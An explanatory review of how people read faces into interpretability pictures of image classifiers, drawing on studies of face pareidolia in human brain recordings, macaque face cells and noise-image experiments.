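# Seeing faces in feature visualisations and saliency maps

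## Feature visualisations, saliency maps and illusory faces

Feature visualisations and saliency maps are pictures that researchers make to study how a computer model processes images. They belong to interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what happens inside trained models. Some of the pictures look like faces, or like heads with eyes. A viewer may conclude that the model has learned to recognise faces, and sometimes it has. But people also see faces in clouds, coffee stains and electrical outlets, so the resemblance is uncertain evidence about the model. How far to trust it depends as much on human face perception as on how the pictures are made.

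### Image networks and their units

These models are neural networks, programs that turn an image into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The input is a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. The first layer of the network multiplies small patches of that grid by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and typically sets any negative total to zero. Each later layer does the same to the output of the layer before it. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score for each category, such as "Egyptian cat" or "computer keyboard". Training adjusts the weights over a large collection of labelled photographs until the scores are usually right, but it doesn't produce a description of what the layers in between compute.

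A unit is one component of such a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't trust your eyes* that the literature uses "unit" for both a single neuron and a channel of a convolutional network. Such a network applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so a channel yields a small map of activations. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) examined a network with 256 channels in its fifth layer. Each channel is a grid of 13 by 13 values, and a high value means that the filter responded strongly at that place in the image.

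One of those channels, number 151, had high activations for human faces, a cat's face and lions' faces. Yosinski and colleagues found it by holding things up to a webcam and watching the activations change. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories. None of the categories is "face", though many of the photographs contain faces. Networks can therefore have units that respond to faces even when nobody trained them to find faces, so it is reasonable to take a face in a unit's feature visualisation seriously.

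### Two kinds of picture

The simplest way to learn what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. Researchers call these dataset examples. Things often appear together in photographs, so if every photograph that activates a unit shows a dog on grass, researchers cannot tell from the photographs alone whether the unit is responding to the dog or the grass.

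A feature visualisation is an attempt to get round this. It is a synthetic image optimised to activate a chosen unit strongly. The computer usually starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation, under constraints that keep the image looking natural. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that did much to set the standard method, presents the technique as a way to separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause.

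A saliency map, also called an attribution map, scores each part of one input image by its supposed importance to one of the model's outputs. The scores are usually shown as a heatmap laid over the image. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) describes saliency methods as highlighting the regions whose variation accompanies changes in the model's output. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give the example of a cat photograph whose heatmap lights up the ears, from which the viewer concludes that the ears mattered most to the classification "cat".

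A feature visualisation is meant to show what a unit responds to in general, across all possible inputs, while a saliency map is meant to show how the model responds to a single image. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) draws a similar contrast between *where* a network looks, which saliency methods address, and *what* it looks for, which the study of units addresses. The difference affects how a face can get into the picture. A feature visualisation has no underlying photograph, so anything face-like in it arose during the optimisation, whereas a saliency map of a portrait is computed from an image that already contains a face.

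### Face pareidolia and the face-selective brain

Face pareidolia is seeing a face where there is none, such as in an electrical outlet, where two slots look like eyes and a hole looks like a mouth. The outlet is a face-like object, an ordinary thing whose parts happen to be arranged so that people see a face in it, and the face they see is an illusory face. Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) recount in *Seeing Faces in Things* that pareidolia is common among healthy people and infants, though doctors once thought it was an early symptom of psychosis. Rhesus macaques also spend longer looking at images of face-like objects. Wardle, Taubert and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, call pareidolia a natural error of the face-detection system.

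Seeing an illusory face is a limited error, because people who see the face usually know that no one is there. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, make this point with a smiling face in wood grain. They also used human annotations of about 4,500 illusory faces in photographs of everyday objects and scenes. Annotators had read only 1,114 as human-like, and the rest as animals, cartoon characters, aliens or something else. "I see a face" is therefore a weaker claim than "I see a human face", and much weaker than "there is a person".

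Several regions of the human brain respond more strongly to faces than to other things. The best known is the fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The fusiform face area*, scanned 15 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In 12 of them, they found a patch of the fusiform gyrus that was more active for faces than for common objects. They then tested this patch with other images. In each of five people, it responded more to intact two-tone faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses. In another five, it responded more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands. These controls help rule out other explanations, such as that the region responds to anything alive or to any human body part. The comparison with hands is evidence against both of these.

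Two other regions come up often in this research: the occipital face area, further back in the visual cortex, and the posterior part of the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the brain. *Predicting Performances on Processing and Memorizing East Asian Faces from Brain Activities* reports a broad consensus that faces engage a network of regions, with these two and the fusiform face area proposed as its "core system". Illusory faces engage part of the same network. Wardle and colleagues found that recorded brain activity differed between illusory faces and matched objects within about a fifth of a second.

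A brain region is called face-selective when it responds more strongly to faces than to other images. A stricter test compares its response to an intact face with its response to the same image with the parts scrambled. Researchers also apply the term and the test to single brain cells and to units in artificial networks. A face-selective unit may still respond to many other things, only less strongly, and the term doesn't describe what the rest of the network does with the unit's output.

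### From a picture to a claim about a model

A viewer goes from looking at a picture to making a claim about a model in three steps. They see a face in the picture, conclude that the unit or the model responds to faces, and then conclude that the model uses faces in its decisions. In ordinary talk, a remark such as "this network looks for faces" may combine all three. *See What I Mean?* (2025) proposes a cognitive model of how people understand explanations and describes a similar process for heatmaps. The most prominent red region draws the viewer's attention, the viewer interprets it using what they know about heatmaps and the model, and they revise their idea of how the model reached its output.

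Leavitt and Morcos list three assumptions that make it feel safe to move from one step to the next. A viewer moves from the first step to the second by assuming that the visualisation is representative of the neuron's behaviour. The third step depends on two more assumptions, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly delineated part of the task and that its behaviour is representative of the whole network's. Each assumption may hold or fail in a given case.

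*Feature Visualization* describes a unit for which the first step succeeds and the second fails, because a viewer can correctly see eyes in the image optimised for it and still be wrong about what the unit responds to. It is unit 143 in a middle layer of GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet. The image shows two eyes and downward-curving edges, which alone would suggest that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. But when the optimisation had to produce several images that differed from each other, some had no eyes and one had edges curving upward. They all had the texture of fur. The photographs that activate the unit were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture were much like those of a dog's coat.

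The second step does seem to hold for channel 151. Yosinski and colleagues plausibly suggest that the network learns to detect faces because they provide useful partial information for a later classification. But activations only show what a channel responds to, not which classifications would change without it. In the best-known example of this gap, one research group found a single neuron in a language model that tracked sentiment. Another group removed it and found, as Leavitt and Morcos report, that the network's ability to detect and label sentiment hardly changed.

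Bau and colleagues studied the two questions separately in a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For the second step, they checked a unit against labelled images. Unit 150 appeared to respond to aeroplanes, though the training data had no aeroplane label. A simple threshold on its activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects in a separate collection with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For the third step, they forced chosen units to output zero and measured how much accuracy fell. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four of the layer's 512 units reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty reduced it to 53.5%, close to guessing.

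Leavitt and Morcos draw a more sceptical lesson from other removal experiments, in which units selective for one class were no more important than unselective ones, and from their own finding that networks trained to have less of this selectivity performed as well or better. The groups disagree partly because Bau and colleagues measured whether a unit matches a concept such as snow, while Leavitt and Morcos measured whether it prefers one output class. Also, when Bau and colleagues removed the twenty ski-resort units, accuracy over all scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%, so an experimenter who looked only at that figure would have judged the units unimportant. Knowing what a unit responds to is therefore not enough to show whether the network relies on it for a particular decision, and researchers have to test its effect on that decision.

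The order of the steps is less clear with a saliency map, because the map concerns a single decision from the start. If the method is sound, a bright patch over a face means that this region contributed to this output, but not necessarily that the model responds to faces as such. The region also contains skin, hair, edges and perhaps glasses, and because the map shows only location, we can't tell from it which of these mattered.

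### Two different errors

People can misread these pictures in two ways. They can see a face that is not there, for example in two dark swirls above a curve in a visualisation that is otherwise all texture. This is face pareidolia in the strict sense. They can also correctly see a face in the picture but misjudge what the model does with it. Geirhos and colleagues altered a network so that its feature visualisations display the Mona Lisa while its behaviour on ordinary photographs stays almost exactly the same. A viewer would be right to see a woman's face in those visualisations but wrong to infer that the units respond to portraits.

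Milder forms of the second mistake are easier to make. Unit 55, in a later layer of GoogLeNet, responds to two types of animal face and also to the bodies of cars, so calling it an animal-face unit is correct but incomplete. *Feature Visualization* also warns that optimising images to differ from one another can cause unrelated eyes to appear. These eyes really are in the image, but they come from the procedure.

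The two mistakes can be hard to tell apart. Unlike a photograph, a feature visualisation does not record a scene that could be checked for a face, so whether it "contains" one depends on whether independent viewers agree, or on some other criterion, such as whether a face detector finds one. Photographs can be ambiguous too. Annotators judged only about half (47%) of the illusory faces in Hamilton and colleagues' collection to be accidental rather than designed, and a face that someone built into an object on purpose is arguably depicted there. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. More viewers, or a scrambled version of the picture, can expose the first mistake but not the second, which calls for real images and experiments on the network.

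### Perception and belief

The worry about faces in interpretability pictures connects two mostly separate literatures. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied when people see illusory faces and what their brains do when it happens. Interpretability researchers have studied how accurately the pictures reflect the models, and some have used psychology to explain why their colleagues read too much into results. Leavitt and Morcos warn that inspecting visualisations can work as a Rorschach test, in which people project their own ideas onto inkblots. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it"*, argues that visualisation both enables and impedes intuitive understanding, because the technical choices behind an image already amount to an interpretation of the model before anyone looks at it. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) connects over-interpretation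 of a model's internals with people's general tendency to find patterns, and cites research on superstition, conspiracy theories and gamblers' fallacies.

These arguments draw analogies from psychological studies of other people doing other tasks. A finding about perception does not by itself show what researchers believe. Someone who sees a smile in wood grain does not conclude that the wood is happy, and an engineer may likewise see a dog's head in a visualisation and suspend judgement about the unit. There is some evidence that the people who make these visualisations do so. *Feature Visualization* itself corrected the dog-head reading of unit 143. Yosinski and colleagues noticed that a channel whose nine strongest training images all suggested it detected dog faces also responded to the flowers on a blanket.

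## Brain recordings of people looking at face-like objects

An electrical outlet can come to look like a face in two ways. It may trigger the brain's face detection almost at once, or a person may first recognise it as an outlet and only then imagine its slots as eyes. Researchers call the slower process reinterpretation. The difference matters for visualisations because people can presumably withhold a comparison they make on reflection more easily than an immediate impression.

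Asking people doesn't settle the matter, because they reply a second or more later, when both routes would lead to the same answer. Several groups have instead recorded brain activity to find when the response to a face-like object starts to differ from the response to an ordinary one.

### The response at 170 milliseconds

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the weak magnetic fields that electrical currents in the brain produce outside the head. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, while functional magnetic resonance imaging lags by seconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging is better at showing where the activity is, which MEG researchers have to estimate from outside the skull. They typically show each kind of picture dozens of times, align the recordings to the moment the picture appeared and average them, so that activity unrelated to the picture largely cancels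 out. Electroencephalography (EEG) works in much the same way but measures voltages on the scalp.

About 170 milliseconds after a face appears, EEG recordings show a dip called the N170, whose counterpart in MEG is the M170. According to *Effects of Closed Mouth vs. Exposed Teeth on Facial Expression Processing*, the N170 is typically larger for faces than for other objects, and there is strong evidence that it originates in the fusiform gyrus. Some researchers dispute that it is specific to faces, and in 2007 one group reported that faces and cars produced equally large N170s. In *Early (N170) activation of face-specific cortex by face-like objects*, Hadjikhani, Kveraga and colleagues (2009) reply that the front of a car looks rather like a face.

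Their own experiment tested that idea with other objects. They recorded nine volunteers with MEG but dropped two because of technical problems related to movement, leaving seven. The black-and-white pictures showed 40 faces with neutral expressions, 41 face-like objects from a book of photographs, and 42 ordinary objects with similar overall shapes. The three sets did not differ significantly in their mix of coarse and fine detail, which could otherwise have affected the brain responses by itself. Each picture stayed on the screen for 700 ms. The volunteers signalled whenever they saw an upside-down face, and the researchers analysed only the upright pictures. In a separate test, eight people judged whether each object looked like a face and said yes to 96.3% of the upright face-like ones.

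In the fusiform face area, real faces produced an early peak at about 130 ms, but face-like objects and ordinary objects did not. At about 165 ms, the responses to faces and face-like objects did not differ significantly, while the response to ordinary objects was clearly different. Hadjikhani and colleagues suggest that the 130 ms peak depends on the oval outline of a head, which most of the objects lacked, and that the arrangement of the parts inside the outline matters slightly later.

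In the superior temporal sulcus, however, responses to face-like objects did not differ significantly from responses to ordinary objects, and responses to real faces differed from both. Face-like objects therefore engaged one part of the face network much as faces did, but engaged the superior temporal sulcus no more than ordinary objects did.

Hadjikhani and colleagues conclude that seeing a face in an object is a relatively early process, not a late reinterpretation. The timing supports this, since 165 ms leaves little time to recognise an outlet and then reinterpret it as a face. But with only seven volunteers, the failure to find a difference between faces and face-like objects is weak evidence that there is none. The volunteers were also watching for upside-down faces throughout, which may have made them more responsive to anything face-like. They weren't asked during the recording whether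 they saw faces in the objects, so the link between the 165 ms response and the experience of seeing a face depends on the separate test.

### A brief resemblance

Wardle and colleagues dealt with the second of these problems by giving people a task that had nothing to do with faces. They tilted each photograph by three degrees and asked participants which way it was tilted. They used 32 photographs of objects with illusory faces, such as peppers, backpacks and coffee cups, and matched each with a photograph of a similar object of the same kind without a face. Another 32 photographs showed human faces, which varied in age, expression and angle about as much as the objects did. Twenty people recruited online rated how easily they could see a face in each picture, from 0 to 10. Human faces averaged 9.96, illusory faces 6.27 and the matched objects 0.70.

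The researchers scanned one group with functional magnetic resonance imaging (16 people gave usable data) and recorded another 22 people with MEG. They analysed both sets of data by decoding, which means training a classifier, a simple statistical program, to identify which of two kinds of picture a person is looking at from the pattern of brain activity, and then testing it on pictures left out of the training. If the classifier does better than chance, brain activity must differ consistently between the two kinds.

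In the fMRI data, a classifier could tell illusory faces from their matched objects in the fusiform and occipital face areas, but not in the other two regions tested, one selective for objects and one for scenes. In the MEG data, classifier accuracy peaked at about 160 ms both for illusory faces against matched objects and for human faces against objects. Only the human-face comparison had a second peak, at about 260 ms.

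Comparing the activity patterns directly explains the missing peak. At 160 ms, illusory faces produced patterns more like those for human faces than matched objects did, but 100 ms later their patterns grouped with those for matched objects. Wardle and colleagues suggest that a loosely tuned process responds to anything roughly face-like, and that later processing corrects its detection errors within about 250 ms.

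"Resolves" may be too strong a word, because the classifier could still tell illusory faces from matched objects for most of the following second, though much less accurately. Viewers also go on seeing the face long after those first few hundred milliseconds, as Wardle and colleagues remark. The early activity may start the illusion, but these recordings do not show what sustains it.

Hadjikhani and colleagues found that human and illusory faces produced similar responses at 165 ms, but at 160 ms a classifier could tell them apart quite well. Two kinds of picture can produce equally strong average responses in one region while the detailed patterns of activity across the brain differ.

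### Electrodes inside the brain

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin. *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (Cerrahoğlu, Jacques and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 44 such patients. The electrodes had 2,695 recording contacts in the regions studied, mostly along the underside of the brain. Some contacts were in the anterior temporal lobe, where functional MRI works poorly because the nearby ear canals distort the signal.

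The patients watched a stream of six photographs per second while looking out for colour changes in a small cross. Most of the photographs showed ordinary objects, but every sixth one, or one per second, showed a face in some streams and a face-like object in others. Brain tissue that responds equally to all the pictures produces a rhythm of six cycles per second. If it responds differently to every sixth picture, it also produces a rhythm of one cycle per second. The size of this slower rhythm measures how selective the response is, without the patients having to make any judgement about faces.

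Real faces produced the slower rhythm at 753 contacts, and face-like objects produced it at only 182. Of those 182 contacts, 162 (89%) also responded selectively to real faces, and the other 20 were scattered and responded weakly. This is good evidence that these regions have no separate area for face-like objects. Despite this overlap, the brain responded quite differently to the two kinds of picture. Only 21.5% of the contacts selective for real faces also responded selectively to face-like objects, and even at these shared contacts, the response to face-like objects was on average 27% as large as the response to faces.

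The timing was much closer. At 39 shared contacts in the lateral part of the fusiform gyrus, the selective response began at about 126 ms for faces and 136 ms for face-like objects, and the two then rose and fell almost in parallel. Contacts that responded strongly to faces also tended to respond strongly to face-like objects, which makes it less likely that the overlap comes from separate groups of neighbouring neurons. The response to face-like objects lasted until about 600 ms, so in this region, at least, the distinction between face-like and ordinary objects lasts longer than the quarter of a second in Wardle and colleagues' account.

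Cerrahoğlu and colleagues offer more than one explanation for the small responses. Face-like objects lack the colours and features of real faces, so they may activate the face network weakly every time. Or they may activate it strongly when the patient sees a face in the object and hardly at all otherwise, which would give a low average. To distinguish between these explanations, patients would need to report on every trial whether they saw a face, and the experiment did not collect such reports.

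### A difference that came late

Romagnano, Kubon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia*, did collect such reports, and they reached a different conclusion. They showed 22 men 14 face-like images of things such as houses and waves, both upright and upside down. Inverting an image keeps all its parts but makes the face much harder to see. Each image appeared for 1.2 seconds, and then the men pressed a key to say whether they'd had the impression of a face. The researchers told them there were no right answers. The men reported a face on 58% of the upright trials and 36% of the inverted ones.

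The MEG analysis mainly compared gamma oscillations on trials when the men reported a face with those on trials when they did not. Gamma oscillations are rhythmic brain activity above about 30 cycles per second, which many researchers associate with perceiving parts as a whole. In the first 0.3 seconds, gamma activity rose on both kinds of trial, mainly in visual areas at the back of the right hemisphere, with no significant difference between the two. A difference appeared only between 0.6 and 1.2 seconds, in the superior temporal sulcus and several other regions. It was largest in the right insula, a deep fold of cortex that researchers have linked to the emotional side of face processing.

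Romagnano and colleagues conclude that a relatively late network plays the decisive role in face pareidolia. They note that their earlier MEG experiment, with face-like arrangements of food, also found similar early gamma activity whether or not people saw a face. That experiment used different pictures, but its healthy control group was the same 22 men, so the two results are not fully independent.

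### Why the results need not conflict

The findings differ partly because the studies analysed mostly different frequencies. Hadjikhani and colleagues filtered out activity above 40 cycles per second before analysing their recordings, and Cerrahoğlu and colleagues filtered out activity above 30 when they measured timing. Romagnano and colleagues analysed the range from 30 to 95, so a response like the one at 165 ms could have occurred in their participants without affecting the gamma activity.

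The experiments also differed in what they compared. The others compared face-like objects with objects that had no face-like arrangement, while Romagnano and colleagues compared trials answered "face" with trials answered "no face", using the same small set of images for both. By their figures, about two in five of the "no face" trials showed an image the right way up, with the face-like arrangement intact, and the inverted images still had all the parts. If the early response depends on such features, it would have occurred on both kinds of trial and left no difference to find. The closely matched images are an advantage, as Romagnano and colleagues say, for studying what separates seeing a face from not seeing one. The comparison is less suited to finding out whether the brain responds early to face-like objects in general.

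Then there is the task. The men had to decide whether they had seen a face and hold on to the answer until the image disappeared, so some of the late activity may belong to the decision and not to the perception. Robinson, Stuart and colleagues (2025), in *Neural correlates reveal separate stages of spontaneous face perception*, raise this objection to explicit face judgements in general. They gave different groups different tasks with the same 300 pictures, which were human faces, illusory faces and matched objects in equal numbers:

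- When 338 people picked the odd one out of three pictures, with no mention of faces, their choices placed illusory faces between human faces and objects.
- When 20 people rated how easily they could see a face, the face-like features counted for more.
- When 22 people had to press a button for "face" or "object" after a glimpse of a tenth of a second or less, they mostly chose "object".

Robinson and colleagues recorded EEG from another 20 people as they looked at the pictures. Activity between 90 and 130 ms after a picture appeared matched the face-like judgements, and activity between 150 and 210 ms matched the sorting into faces and objects. The order agrees with Wardle and colleagues' finding, though the shift came earlier. The exact timings probably depend on the equipment, the pace of the pictures and the analysis, so it would be unwise to rely on them much.

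Even a clear early response, such as one at 165 ms to an electrical outlet, doesn't prove that the person experienced seeing a face. *Early ERPs dissociate subjectively nonconscious low- and high-level face processing* showed 40 people real faces for 17 ms, sometimes followed immediately by a masking image. In the masked trials that participants gave the lowest possible awareness rating, the N170 to faces still differed from the N170 to scrambled faces and blank ovals, though by a smaller margin.

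Some behavioural evidence supports the faster route. In *A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision*, Saurels, Peluso and Taubert (2024) asked people to move their eyes as fast as they could towards either faces or food. They reasoned that people should look sooner at objects that contain illusory faces if those faces engage rapid face detection, and they found an advantage for such objects away from the centre of gaze.

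On balance, the evidence for an early face-related response to face-like objects is good. Different laboratories have found it using MEG, EEG and implanted electrodes, mostly in experiments where participants were not looking for faces. The evidence that this response determines whether a person sees a face is much weaker. Romagnano and colleagues made the most direct comparison and found no early difference, but they used one measure and tested one group of men.

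### Parts or arrangement

The human recordings also don't show whether the early response is to the parts of a face-like object that resemble eyes and a mouth, or to the arrangement of those parts. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in macaques, whose brains have patches of face-selective cells that researchers can record from directly.

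The recordings came from 371 sites in the central and more forward parts of the inferior temporal cortex of eight monkeys. Each site picked up the combined activity of several cells. The monkeys saw 100 objects with illusory faces and 100 matched objects without them. Face-selective sites responded more to the objects with illusory faces, and sites that responded more selectively to real faces also tended to respond more selectively to illusory ones. So far, this agrees with the human results.

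The researchers then cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them, which kept the parts but destroyed the arrangement. When a hundred people recruited online rated some of the same pictures, shuffling lowered the average face rating from 7.2 to 1.8 out of 10. It affected the monkeys' face-selective sites less. Sharma and colleagues measured the gap between the illusory faces and the matched objects, in standard deviations, before and after shuffling. About 15% of the gap remained in the human ratings, compared with 37% at the monkeys' central sites and 57% at the forward ones.

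The contrast was sharper when the quarters were shown one at a time. The quarters containing the "eyes" produced 75% of the original preference at the central sites and 78% at the forward ones, against about 15% in the human ratings. When an egg yolk that serves as an eye in the full picture was shown by itself, people saw only an egg yolk, but the cells still responded. How face-like people found a picture explained at most about 2% of the variation in the responses of individual face-selective sites. A model that Sharma and colleagues fitted only to the sites' responses to ordinary objects could predict which sites would prefer illusory faces.

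They conclude that these cells respond mainly to local features that are common in faces but also occur elsewhere, whereas people need the whole arrangement to see a face. They leave open whether this difference is between cells and perception or between monkeys and humans. Monkeys look longer at face-like objects, but this may only reflect a tendency to look at small round things, so nobody can be sure that they see the illusion. The human ratings and the monkey recordings are also different kinds of measurement, and a fair test would repeat the shuffling with recordings from human face-selective regions.

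Other work on monkeys adds to the doubt about what face-selective cells detect. Sharma and colleagues found much weaker responses to illusory faces than to real ones, and the title of a paper by Koyano, Taubert and colleagues (2025), *Face pareidolia minimally engages macaque face-selective neurons*, suggests an even smaller effect. The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026) describes a study in which cells in the face patches responded at first to any object and later only to faces. If human cells behave the same way, the earliest activity in a face-selective region may not be specific to faces.

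*Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* comes closest to the methods of interpretability. Face neurons also respond somewhat to clocks, fruits and single eyes, which motivated the study. An algorithm evolved synthetic images to activate these neurons strongly, much as feature visualisation does for a unit, and people then assessed the images.

Sharma and colleagues warn against interpreting a cell's responses by what a human observer sees in the picture, because the observer may be "imposing the biases of human perception itself" on the cell. They were writing about neurons, but a person who labels a unit from its visualisation runs the same risk.

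### From photographs to visualisations

The brain recordings of people bear only on the first of the three steps in reading an interpretability picture, which is seeing a face in it. They make it plausible that a face-like pattern in a visualisation would produce a face-related response before the viewer has had time to think about the unit. None of the experiments tested this, because none used feature visualisations or saliency maps.

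These studies used pictures in which a face was easy to see. Cerrahoğlu and colleagues chose their 86 face-like objects from a set of 224 using a test of how face-like they were, and people saw a face in nearly all of the objects that Hadjikhani and colleagues used. The pictures were also clear photographs of familiar things, whereas a feature visualisation is often a tangle of repeated texture in unnatural colours, with no recognisable object. That might weaken the early response, because the eyes and mouth are less distinct. It might also make the face harder to dismiss, because the later shift that Wardle and colleagues observed was towards the object, and a feature visualisation may not contain one. Experiments in which people report faces in pure noise are closer to this situation.

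Knowledge may still be able to correct the impression of a face after an early brain response. The researchers did not vary what participants knew about the pictures or ask them to draw any conclusion from the faces they saw. The closest test is Robinson and colleagues' sorting task, in which people who had seen an illusory face for a tenth of a second or less still mostly pressed the button for "object".

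## Experiments on when people report faces in noise and texture

Visual noise is a random pattern of light and dark. Like many interpretability pictures, it contains no recognisable object. People who report a face in it may be responding to a chance arrangement of blobs, to what they expect to see, or to what they think the experimenter wants.

The brain responds early to face-like objects, which suggests rapid detection more than later reinterpretation. Noise leaves more room for interpretation than these objects do, and researchers have run several experiments to measure how much.

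### The same noise, searched for faces and for letters

The best-known experiment is *Seeing Jesus in toast* (2014), by Liu, Li and colleagues. According to Live Science's *Why It's Perfectly Normal to See Jesus in Toast*, 20 Chinese men looked at noisy images in an fMRI scanner. The first training images had real faces under the noise. The faces became harder to find as the training went on, and the last training images were pure noise, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Closer Look at the Face in Your Toast*. The researchers told the men that half of the images contained a face, but none of the images in the test after training did.

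The men still reported a face in 34% of the test images. They also did the task with letters in place of faces, and reported a letter in 38%. Hughes (2014), in *Why Do We See the Man in the Moon?*, adds that the letter session was a week after the face session and used exactly the same noise. The men must therefore have reported faces in one session and letters in the other because of what they were looking for.

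*The neural correlates of illusory face perception*, a conference poster by Feng, Liu and colleagues with the same percentages, also compares activity in several brain regions. The right fusiform face area was the only one where the difference in activity between "yes" and "no" answers depended on whether people were looking for faces or letters. The left fusiform face area and both occipital face areas were more active when people reported seeing either one. Feng and colleagues suggest that the right fusiform face area combines expectations from the prefrontal cortex with input from the eyes. This is plausible, but a difference in activity doesn't show which region influenced which.

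### Reverse correlation

A person who has heard that half the images contain a face might simply press "face" now and then. Liu and colleagues checked for this with a method called reverse correlation, which recovers the pattern that guided someone's answers. In its simplest form it has three steps:

1. Show the observer a large number of random noise images and record "face" or "no face" for each.
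2. At every pixel position, average the brightness over all the images the observer called "face". Do the same for the images called "no face".
3. Subtract the second average from the first. A negative value means that the observer tended to answer "face" when that spot was dark.

The result is called a classification image. If the observer had pressed keys at random, both averages would approach the same even grey and the difference would be blank, as cogsci.nl explains. If the observer instead compares each image with a rough idea of a face, they will answer "face" slightly more often when an image happens to have dark patches where the eyes would go. Averaging cancels what the chosen images do not have in common and leaves the dark eye patches.

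A face in the classification image therefore comes from the observer's sorting, since the complete set of noise images has no face in it. Someone who sorted the same images by their likeness to a letter would produce a letter. The classification image shows what the observer was looking for, though not necessarily what they saw in any single image.

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed people white noise, in which every pixel varies independently. The observers firmly believed that they saw the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. Gosselin and Schyns then used reverse correlation to produce pictures of what the observers had been looking for. The observers had only verbal instructions and saw no example images. In the smile experiment, however, the outline of a face was visible, so they had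 to imagine only the mouth.

Smith, Gosselin and Schyns extended this to whole faces in 2012. Neuroskeptic's *The Hidden Face Within* describes how five people each judged more than 10,000 random black-and-white grids after being told that half contained a face. They reported a face in 44% of the grids, and all of them were shocked to learn that none of the grids contained one. Two of the classification images showed fairly clear eyes, a nose and a mouth, two were less coherent, and the fifth hardly looked like a face. The faces also differed from person to person.

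In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the subtraction produced a crude face shape, and Hughes reports that people with more activity in the right fusiform face area had more face-like results. This is evidence that people weren't pressing keys at random, but the pictures are based on only hundreds of images per person. Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011), from the same research group, warn in *Faces in the mist* that even 480 complex noise images are too few for a reliable classification image from one observer.

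### How instructions change the number of reports

Rieth and colleagues dealt with this by pooling many observers. Across three experiments, 699 students looked for faces or letters in the same 480 noise images, each shown for up to 600 ms. The instructions included the sentence "You should respond with the presence of a face about half the time."

Their training data show how much the reports depended on the images and instructions the students were given. In the first two training blocks of the basic face experiment, half of the images contained a real face and half were pure noise. The students found about 96% of the real faces and mistook only 5 or 6% of the noise images for faces. In the third block the researchers removed the real faces without saying so and encouraged the students to keep answering "face" about half the time. Reports of faces in noise rose to 29%, and then to 39% in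 the main experiment. These figures leave out students who did badly on the easy faces or reported almost no faces in the noise. With everyone included, the figure for the main experiment was 32%.

The students saw the same kind of noise as before, but they no longer had real faces to compare it with, they knew that the task would get harder, and they were probably trying to give the requested number of "face" answers. The experiment cannot separate these influences. It does show that how often people report faces in noise is not fixed by the noise or by human vision.

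Most of the students were convinced afterwards that faces or letters had appeared on some trials. But the pooled classification image for faces showed only scattered dark patches, more of them on the left. When the researchers drew a head-sized oval on every image, a pattern of eyes, nose and mouth emerged. Rieth and colleagues suggest that without the oval, people had found small face-like patterns in different places, which blurred together in the average. A rounded shape in a visualisation may have the same effect as the oval, since it indicates where the eyes and mouth should go.

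Zimmermann, Stratil and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory face detection in pure noise images*, found a reason to distrust these reports. They scanned nine people during a similar task and failed to reproduce the earlier group result in the face-selective regions. Four of the nine had strong activity there when they reported a face, while the other five had none, even by a lenient statistical standard. Whether someone showed this activity had no detectable relation to how often they answered "face". The researchers questioned three of the five some months later, and two admitted that they had seen no faces and had pressed the button because they thought they were supposed to. Nine people are too few to estimate how common this is, but a figure such as 34% may include "face" answers from people who saw none.

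### Dark spots, symmetry and texture

Feature visualisations usually have more structure than random blobs. Paras and Webster (2013), in *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception*, used richer textures, with coarse and fine detail in roughly the proportions found in natural scenes. Observers saw few faces in these textures, and those were indistinct, until the researchers made the left half of each image mirror the right. Observers then saw many faces, stacked along the middle like those on a totem pole.

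Eight people marked more than 1,000 faces and drew their features. They marked eyes in 95% of the faces, and the eyes were usually darker than their surroundings. Noses and mouths were less consistent and could be light or dark. Of the faces, 21% looked human and 44% looked like other mammals. Nearly all were upright, and turning an image upside down made people see different faces in it.

Paras and Webster then reversed light and dark on one side of the images, so that the shapes still matched but a dark spot on the left had a bright spot opposite it on the right. People stopped finding faces along the middle and found them all over the image, wherever dark spots could serve as eyes. A pair of dark spots seems to be nearly enough for people to see a face, and once they have settled on the eyes, they can read nearby lines as brows, cheekbones or wrinkles. This may be why chance faces can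 look so detailed.

The observers searched for faces without a time limit, and Paras and Webster acknowledge that this may have increased the number they found. In a further test, three people passively viewed blurred noise with two dark spots added. Other observers had rated such images as more face-like than plain noise, but the images did not produce the N170 response that real faces did. A test of three people is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the early brain response seen for face-like objects occurs whenever someone reports a face in a texture.

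### Why intermediate complexity produces the most faces

Hamilton and colleagues asked why we don't see faces everywhere. They proposed two mathematical models in which illusory faces are most common in moderately complex images.

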